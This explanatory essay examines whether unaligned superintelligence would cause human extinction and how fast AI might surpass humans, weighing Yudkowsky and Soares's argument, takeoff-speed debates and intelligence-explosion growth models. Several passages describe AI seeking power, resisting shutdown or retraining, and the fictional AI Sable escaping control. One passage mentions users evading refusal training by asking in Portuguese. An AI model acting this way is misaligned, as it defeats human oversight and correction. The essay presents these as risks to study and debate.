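# Would Unaligned Superintelligence Cause Human Extinction, and Would It Arrive Suddenly?

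## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Some AI researchers believe that if anyone builds an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, using anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for this view in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. Soares is MIRI's president.

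Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). On their book's companion website, under the heading *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they describe machines that turn the Earth's surface into their own infrastructure and give off enough waste heat to boil the oceans, and they say they mean this literally. Their claim is not about any existing system, and they do not claim to know when a dangerous one will arrive or how it would kill us. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that they treat such details as "hard calls" and the outcome as an easy one, just as a spectator can be sure that the chess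 program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict the moves.

Some readers who accept the danger object to the word "will". A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Book Review*, agrees with the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". MIRI's own wording is sometimes a little softer too. *The Problem*, its 2025 statement, calls extinction the "expected outcome", and MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. A good reason to think that things might turn out well would refute the claim that extinction is certain, but the danger could still be grave.

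### The terms

A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* reserves the term for AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including military activity. This definition assumes part of the argument, because an AI that surpasses all of humanity at war would, more or less by definition, win a war against humanity. Under the weaker definition, whether the AI would win remains an open question.

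Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its developers or humanity intend, and an AI is misaligned when this fails. Having a "goal" here doesn't imply having feelings. The chess engine Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and changes its plan when an opponent blocks it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that it "wants" to win in this sense.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Extinction is the death of every human. Many people who accept takeover as a real possibility doubt extinction. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but that whether people would then die out is much more controversial.

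Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Some writers measure speed by economic output instead. Under one common test, which *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes and then criticises, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. But AI might improve gradually and still have little effect on output until very late, so the same takeoff would be slow by the technology and fast by the economic figures. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes speed from discontinuity. Progress is discontinuous if it skips some intermediate levels of ability, and even extremely fast progress can pass through all of them.

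### Three meanings of "default"

People on several sides of this debate say that extinction, or loss of control, is the "default" outcome. They are assuming a condition that the word leaves unstated, and it is not always the same one.

Often the condition is that companies build ASI with present methods and put about as much effort into safety as they do now, as in the book's thesis. But "default" can also suggest that developers train a system to be as capable as possible and nobody tries to shape or check its goals. And sometimes the speaker assumes that the ASI is misaligned and asks what follows. MIRI answers that question separately in its briefing, where it says that an ASI "without worthwhile goals" would be very likely to cause our extinction.

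Take an imaginary engineer. She thinks that a superintelligence would come out misaligned 80% of the time if nobody tried to prevent it, and 10% of the time with the effort that companies now make. If it did come out misaligned, she thinks the odds that everyone dies are even. Leave aside deaths caused by an ASI that does what its makers want, and suppose that her even odds hold however the misalignment came about. Then her probability of extinction is:

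- 50% given a misaligned ASI
- 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% given an ASI that nobody tried to align
- 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% given an ASI built on the present course

She can say without contradiction that the chance of extinction is 50% and that it is 5%. Listeners will assume she agrees with Yudkowsky if they hear only the first figure, or with the sceptics if they hear only the second.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the three figures are nearly equal despite their different conditions, because they think that present safety work has almost no effect on the goals an ASI would end up with and that a misaligned ASI would almost surely kill everyone. A critic can dispute either belief. Someone who thinks present safety work helps a great deal can reject their conclusion about the present course and still share all their fears about a misaligned ASI.

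The present course is also hard to define, because methods will change. Kraus considers it an open question what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If engineers align an ASI some years from now, using techniques developed step by step from today's, a defender of the book could say that those techniques were no longer "remotely like" current ones. A critic could disagree, and it is not obvious who would be right. The claim is easier to test as a forecast of what companies will do, including how they improve their methods, if governments don't intervene. MIRI's figure of over 90% is roughly that sort of forecast.

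### The steps

Laid out in order, the argument has six steps, each of which supposes that the earlier ones hold.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this eventually, since companies are openly trying and stand to profit, AI may take over AI research, and no law of physics caps machine minds at the human level.
2. It arrives too fast for correction. AI goes from too weak to be a threat to strong enough to take control before people can find and repair what is wrong with it.
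3. Its goals differ from ours. Engineers do not write an AI's goals into it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the drives that result to come apart from what anyone wanted.
4. It seeks power. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, and people who might switch the system off or change its goals are in the way.
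5. It wins. The AI outthinks and outworks whatever people, institutions and other machines oppose it.
6. Humans die. No hatred need come into it; the AI puts the land, energy and materials that people live on to some other use.

Sceptics expect different outcomes depending on which step they reject. Someone who rejects step 3 expects a superintelligence that does what people want, while someone who rejects step 5 may be sure that AI will turn against us but also that we can contain it. Someone who rejects only step 6 expects AI to take control and people to survive, which many would also call a catastrophe.

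In *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, the research group AI Impacts sets out a shorter, related argument that some superhuman systems will have goals, that those goals will be bad enough to put human survival or something comparable at stake, and that the systems will probably achieve them. The group notes that whether such an argument succeeds is a quantitative question, not an analytical one. A sceptic therefore does not have to refute any step outright, because moderate doubts about several steps can make the conclusion much less likely. Likewise, the other side can make a case for alarm without proving anything.

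AI Impacts' argument has no premise about speed. Judging by the outline on their companion website, neither do the four chapters in which Yudkowsky and Soares build their core case. They argue in chapter 3 that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, in chapter 4 that these would not be ends any human intended, in chapter 5 that the machines would do better by taking resources we need to live, and in chapter 6 that the machines could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the planet uninhabitable. Earlier versions of the argument, by contrast, put step 2 at the centre.

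### Where the argument came from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky took up the idea and later wrote a technical report on its dynamics, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

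According to Collier, Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but turned to the dangers soon afterwards. He set out his mature view mostly between 2005 and 2008, much of it on blogs. In that view, a single AI improves itself until it exceeds all of humanity combined, the process distorts whatever values its makers gave it, and keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to achieve its resulting goals. Followers and critics nicknamed the runaway process "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one project could leap so far ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated the point at length and later published the exchange as a book.

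The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these worries to a much larger audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) describes the book as highly influential in spreading the idea that superintelligent systems might take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the pace of takeoff, Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

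In the blog-era argument, the explosion both gave the AI the power to win (step 5) and spoiled its goals (step 3). The 2025 book instead attributes the bad goals to the way engineers train modern AI. Collier criticizes the book for this. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and she finds it suspicious that the technology changed completely but the conclusion stayed the same. A defender can reply that the danger never depended on how people build the machine. Either way, the newer argument needs its own support, and a reader who finds the explosion far-fetched has not thereby refuted the book.

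### How much depends on speed

A fast takeoff supports step 2 directly. It also strengthens step 3, because researchers would have little time to discover that a system's goals had gone wrong and would be relying on methods they had tested only on much weaker systems. Step 5 becomes stronger too, because an AI that gains years of progress in weeks would face no rival machines of similar ability and no prepared defences. Speed barely changes the case for power-seeking, since resources are equally useful to an AI whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years. Speed alone also does not settle whether an AI in control would let people live.

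Collier argues that the book's case depends on such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence. In her view, that follows only if existing systems are so unlike the dangerous one that we can learn nothing useful from studying them. She thinks we would get more than one try if progress were continuous, even if it were fast. She complains that the book mentions fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never defends it.

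In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defender of the book answered her by comparing the problem to an asteroid on course for Earth. Our experience with spacecraft would help, but we would still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid, because a miss would kill everyone. On this view, slow progress gives people valuable practice on easier problems but not a second try at the first system able to take over. The same writer points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their fictional takeover around an AI, Sable, that cannot improve itself very far until humanity has already lost control.

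A slow takeoff also doesn't guarantee that rival systems will keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait and then act together. A single leader might also gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), enough to dominate everyone else. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* offers a conjectural argument that the lead needed for this shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up. It roughly estimates that an initial lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough if the leader kept it for a few years, and that leads of that size are reasonably common today.

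In the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her language about "foom" as too extreme, but she maintained that the story needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. She says that Sable, the AI in the story, more or less wakes up overnight with the ability and the desire to escape. One commenter objected that Sable has the same general abilities it always had, and that the change is mostly one of degree. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what its predecessors did, lessons from those predecessors ought to help contain it. Someone pointed out in reply that the book traces Sable's thoughts back to models of 2024, which had already been caught reasoning about how to avoid retraining, and that it also explains why old safeguards might not carry over. In the book's example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse forbidden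 requests, and users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the training. Collier also doubts that there is any one level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. In her view, AIs might exceed human experts across a wide range of ability and still be unable to take over alone, and much would depend on how people respond in the meantime.

Kraus finds the same gap. He sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. If there is no such divide, he thinks using each generation of AI to help align the next could keep working.

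I think the defenders are right that there is still a critical try even if progress is slow. If AI keeps improving, some system or group of systems will be the first that could win if misaligned, even if nobody can say when. But the argument also needs a reason to expect that methods that worked on weaker systems will fail at that point. A fast takeoff would be one. If takeoff is slow, the defenders need another, and one possible reason is that an AI has no use for scheming until it is strong enough to benefit from it, so earlier models would give little warning. *Contra Collier on IABIED* raises this possibility and says it is hard to judge whether the first dangerous system will resemble current ones. So the slow version of the argument still supports serious worry about extinction, but not the certainty in the book's title.

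## Why AI abilities might rise quickly past human level

An AI that could do a skilled person's job would immediately have large advantages over that person. It could work faster, its owners could run many copies, and the copies could share what they learned. It would have these advantages even if human engineers did all the work of improving it, whereas in the classic story of a fast takeoff, the AI improves its own design. No one knows of a reason why its abilities should stop at the human level.

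### Speed, copying and shared learning

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had members of the public argue about politics by text chat with AI systems and with champion debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. The speed advantage may extend to slower work, since a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the forecaster a week.

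Copying matters even more, because raising and training one expert takes about twenty years, while a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the OpenAI staff who used its coding agent most were already regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work out of a single day by running several agents at once.

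People pass on skills slowly, by teaching. Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, suggests that if millions of AI workers pooled what they learned on the job, they could accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do. Developers can also make an AI practise in ways no person could. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes startups that wipe a forecasting bot's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and have it predict that event again with different instructions, as often as they like.

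Human ability need not be a ceiling for AI, because evolution built the human brain under tight limits on size and energy, and data centres face no comparable limits. Chess programs kept improving after they reached grandmaster level. Some tasks do have limits that come from the physical world, and greater intelligence can't remove them. For example, weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

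An essay in the magazine Persuasion objects that intelligence is a loose name for many different skills rather than a measurable quantity, and that nearly every real process of improvement levels off. Both points may be true, but they offer little reassurance. An AI far better than people at hacking, engineering and strategy would be dangerous whether or not those skills add up to a single quantity, and its improvement could level off well above human level.

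### Counting the copies

How many AI researchers could one company run? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an estimate. Their 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They start from the number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day, and divide it by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work:

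10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The divisor comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

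The estimate assumes that an AI with an expert's skill would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost much more. The models used half a million tokens while attempting the tasks, and they may need far more to match an expert. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens on a typical day. Half a million tokens would cost $5 at $10 per million, Epoch AI's price for text written by GPT-5. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' agents may do more than one person's work and the bill includes text the agents read as well as text they write. But even if each expert-level AI researcher needed a hundred times as much computing as Chan and colleagues assume, the company could still run 200,000 of them.

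Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI, whose median estimate was lower, at 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI combined two ways of estimating how many tokens a day's work takes. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens per working day, in which case OpenAI could run 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, and gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. A cruder method, which divides the company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

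These figures all depend on the company switching its computers from serving paying customers to doing research. They also apply only to work that the AI can do, and nobody thinks present systems can do everything a researcher does. Twenty million AI researchers would also duplicate each other's work and have to wait for computing time to run experiments. Still, the estimate gives a reason to expect rapid change even if no single model is brilliant, because once a model is good enough to replace a researcher, its owner can run a huge number of copies at once.

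That change would be less abrupt if slightly worse models had already taken over most of the work. Whether they would have done so is one of the main questions in an old dispute.

### Jumps or a steady climb

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump in AI abilities is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lineages separated several million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet chimpanzees have developed nothing close to the technology that took humans to the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest improvement in a mind's design can greatly increase its abilities, and that AI might go through a similar change. He also thinks the distance between a dull person and a genius is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so AI would cross it quickly.

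In their 2008 debate, Hanson argued instead that humans pulled ahead because they could share what they learned through language and culture, and the benefits built up over a very long time across many people. He expected AI to improve in the same piecemeal way. Most useful innovations are small, and firms buy, copy and leak them, so he thought ability would rise across a whole industry rather than inside one machine.

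Hanson's account weakens the analogy, since AI already learns from the culture that humans took so long to build. But if better sharing of knowledge gave humans their advantage, machines that could copy a skill from one to another in seconds might gain a similar advantage over us.

In another reply, his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that chimpanzees were bad at technology partly because evolution did not select them for it, as it hardly mattered to their survival. A species selected for useful engineering might have improved steadily. AI companies do select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find the easy gains early. More generally, Christiano argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expected weaker systems to transform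 the world before the powerful ones arrived.

Christiano proposed the economic test described earlier, as AI Impacts notes. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows at roughly 3% and takes more than twenty years to double. Christiano and Yudkowsky could expect superintelligence at dates only a few years apart and still disagree about whether the world would look almost normal the day before it arrived.

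### How fast AI has crossed the human range

Recent benchmarks offer a partial test, and scores on some of them have risen very quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later. In between, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026), as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some early models may have lost marks unfairly, but this probably explains at most a small part of the rise.

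ARC-AGI-3 sets puzzles in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best AI score of 0.5% in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). It later reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages what it remembers. That harness used features that OpenAI had designed, so the lower score is the one to compare with earlier models. Still, the change of harness raised Astra's score by 37 points without a new model.

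Even on the lower figure, the rise took less than six months. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would not stay near human level for long, but scores passed through intermediate levels, and several companies' models contributed to the rise. The dates also don't show how long AI took to cross the whole human range. Designers choose problems that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark start near zero, and nearly everyone alive would probably fail to score even 5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

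Forecasting tournaments are more informative because they rank AI directly against people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports the results of bots that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, entered in its own seasonal cup. In summer 2025 its bot came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered most of the questions. In spring 2026 a newer bot did only slightly better, coming 33rd of 54. But an AI from a specialist startup came third that spring, and another developer's AI won the summer cup in September. AI went from the middle of the field to the top in about a year, though the systems that reached the top were of a different kind from Metaculus's bots.

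### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They separate new methods, such as language models, from the products built with them and from the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of the knowledge in a business is not written down, and privacy rules stop firms from pooling the rest, which limits the shared learning that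 Epoch AI describes.

Medicine offers some support. Prospect recounts that Geoffrey Hinton had said nine years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when he said this.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI diffuses slowly would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. The argument is about AI's effects on society, and an AI could become superhuman in a laboratory while hospitals were still arranging to buy it. AI companies have also been quick to adopt their own tools. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote only a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025, but more than four-fifths of it by May 2026. Slow diffusion would protect people from a dangerous AI only if the AI needed wide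 adoption before it could do harm.

Their second argument is more directly about ability. Like Hanson, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools more than to brains, and they expect people working with AI to keep up with AI. They think human slowness matters in few real tasks. In many others, they say, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts both among predictions that have already proved false or soon will.

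**Forecasting.** In the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it. As the Hindustan Times notes, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. The questions also went well beyond geopolitics, to a virus outbreak and the price of oil. And the humans competed as individuals, whereas the prediction was particularly about teams.

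A contest between a team of professionals and a team of bots comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor described. The professionals still won Metaculus's tournament of January to April 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AIs statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. AI was well behind a year or so earlier, and nothing suggests that it will stop at a tie, though a tie is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if people were already near the limit. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. AI may still have weak spots. According to experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, it remained worse than the top humans at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

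In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. The 56 debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted people's stated opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They remained 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, which asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

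The prediction itself is still untested, because none of this required anyone to act seriously against their own interests. Changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up £20, because people often give to charity willingly. The effects also faded. AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

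The reasoning behind it has fared worse. If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten champion debaters so consistently. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Its advantage seems to have come from how many factual claims, true or not, it could fit into a conversation. The forecaster in Telling the Future likewise thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do in a short time. So speed appears to matter a great deal in both fields Narayanan and Kapoor chose.

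## How AI research done by AI could accelerate itself

A company that could run millions of AI researchers could have them work on AI itself. They would look for better training methods, better data and more efficient code. Each success would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would then look for further improvements. Older technologies have loops like this too, since engineers design computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips. Chan and colleagues think the loop in AI software may differ because AI would do so much of the work of producing the next generation. A company can also put an improved AI back to work almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction before it helps. Researchers therefore often assume a fixed stock of chips and ask whether software improvements alone could make progress faster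 and faster, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

The loop doesn't guarantee an explosion, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

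| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (slowing case) | Months taken | Papers needed (accelerating case) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into the first eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, efficiency would keep doubling every two months.

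### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho recount in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Chan and colleagues write it for AI as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it as algorithmic efficiency, so that when A doubles, an AI reaches the same ability with half the computing power.
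- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) is the return to adding labour at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate of A halves every time A doubles.

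While people do the research, the size of the workforce doesn't depend directly on A. Under full automation it does. If twice the efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, then E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research effort, is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the example with the papers, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but the percentage rate falls.

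Setting E proportional to A makes sense if A is the efficiency of running AI. But if A is the efficiency of training it, a higher A gives the company more capable AIs rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that research labour still rises in proportion to A, which they concede is questionable.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks.

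For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times, since log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks. If the same calculation continues, all the remaining doublings take less than two more months in total, and A becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. Such singular growth can't happen in reality. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. They also warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

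The assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months may be too long, since companies already achieve roughly that pace with mostly human researchers. Forethought expects a much larger AI workforce to speed up progress as soon as it arrives, perhaps cutting the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month, the growth rate would rise tenfold in less than four months.

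The value of λ is a more serious problem. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Economists usually expect the opposite. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, caps λ at 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of other research fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs.

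The figure of 1.40 probably reflects a shortage of data. When research labour and software quality both grow at steady rates, the equation determines only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 fits just as well as the values Chan and colleagues use. Erdil and colleagues show that to estimate λ and β separately, researchers need to know A on at least four dates, and more if the measurements are noisy. For AI, researchers have had little more than an average trend.

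So r could be about right even if λ is much too high. The conclusion that progress accelerates would still hold, but the timetable would change, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at about 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. Progress with λ at 0.5 still counts as an explosion by the test of r, but governments and safety researchers would have more than twice as long to respond as in the original example.

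### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labour. Forethought does this for algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. This makes r about 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with great caution, since most programmers do not work on inventing better algorithms.

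Chan and colleagues rely on more careful estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% intervals are:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Only the last interval, for language models, is entirely above 1. Within that interval, the acceleration would range from very gradual at the low end to extremely rapid at the high end.

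Ho and Whitfill measured software quality using existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved in each subfield, and research labour by counting the people who had published papers in that subfield. They combined the two using Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and adjusts it to fit the evidence. Erdil and colleagues, who developed this estimation method, recommend it when data are scarce because it at least shows how uncertain the answer is. But with so little data, the answer also depends a good deal on the starting range.

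Counting authors is a weak way to measure research labour, partly because ideas move between subfields. Today's language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, but a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. Authors also contribute very unequally, and companies don't have to publish what their staff discover.

Estimates of r can rise or fall depending on whom one counts as a researcher. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues note, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in labour means a lower r. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in a study of research productivity, but gave up because they couldn't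 count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. Since nobody believes that assumption, this result suggests that the data can establish little.

Results from other kinds of software vary too. Forethought collects central estimates by Epoch AI of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for solvers for logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Most of these are above 1, which is some evidence that software can improve faster than the effort behind it grows. But the estimates vary so widely that one field's estimate is a poor guide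 to another's.

### Reasons r might be lower or higher

All the AI estimates come from years when computing power was growing very quickly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, so some of the progress attributed to their labour may have come from the extra chips. Some inventions also work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which greatly improves performance when developers train with a lot of computing power but helps much less when they train with little. Forethought notes that each increase in scale may also have made new, easy discoveries available to researchers. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so these easy discoveries would run out and r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

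Other omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates consider only the main phase of training. They leave out later fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task, both of which have made AI much more useful. Forethought thinks that counting these improvements might double r, and that counting new abilities, as well as cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. For example, a company would gain more from an AI that can have an important new idea than from a thousand more copies of one that can't.

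Forethought's best guess from the historical evidence is that r is between 1 and 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would be fixed. The adjustments are informal guesses, each large enough to move r across the threshold, so the final range depends as much on judgement as on measurement.

The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use are based on the efficiency of training AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of running it. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns in both. The price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of this to software. That could mean r is higher for running AI than for training it, but only if the research effort devoted to cutting running costs has not grown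 just as fast.

### The chance of an explosion

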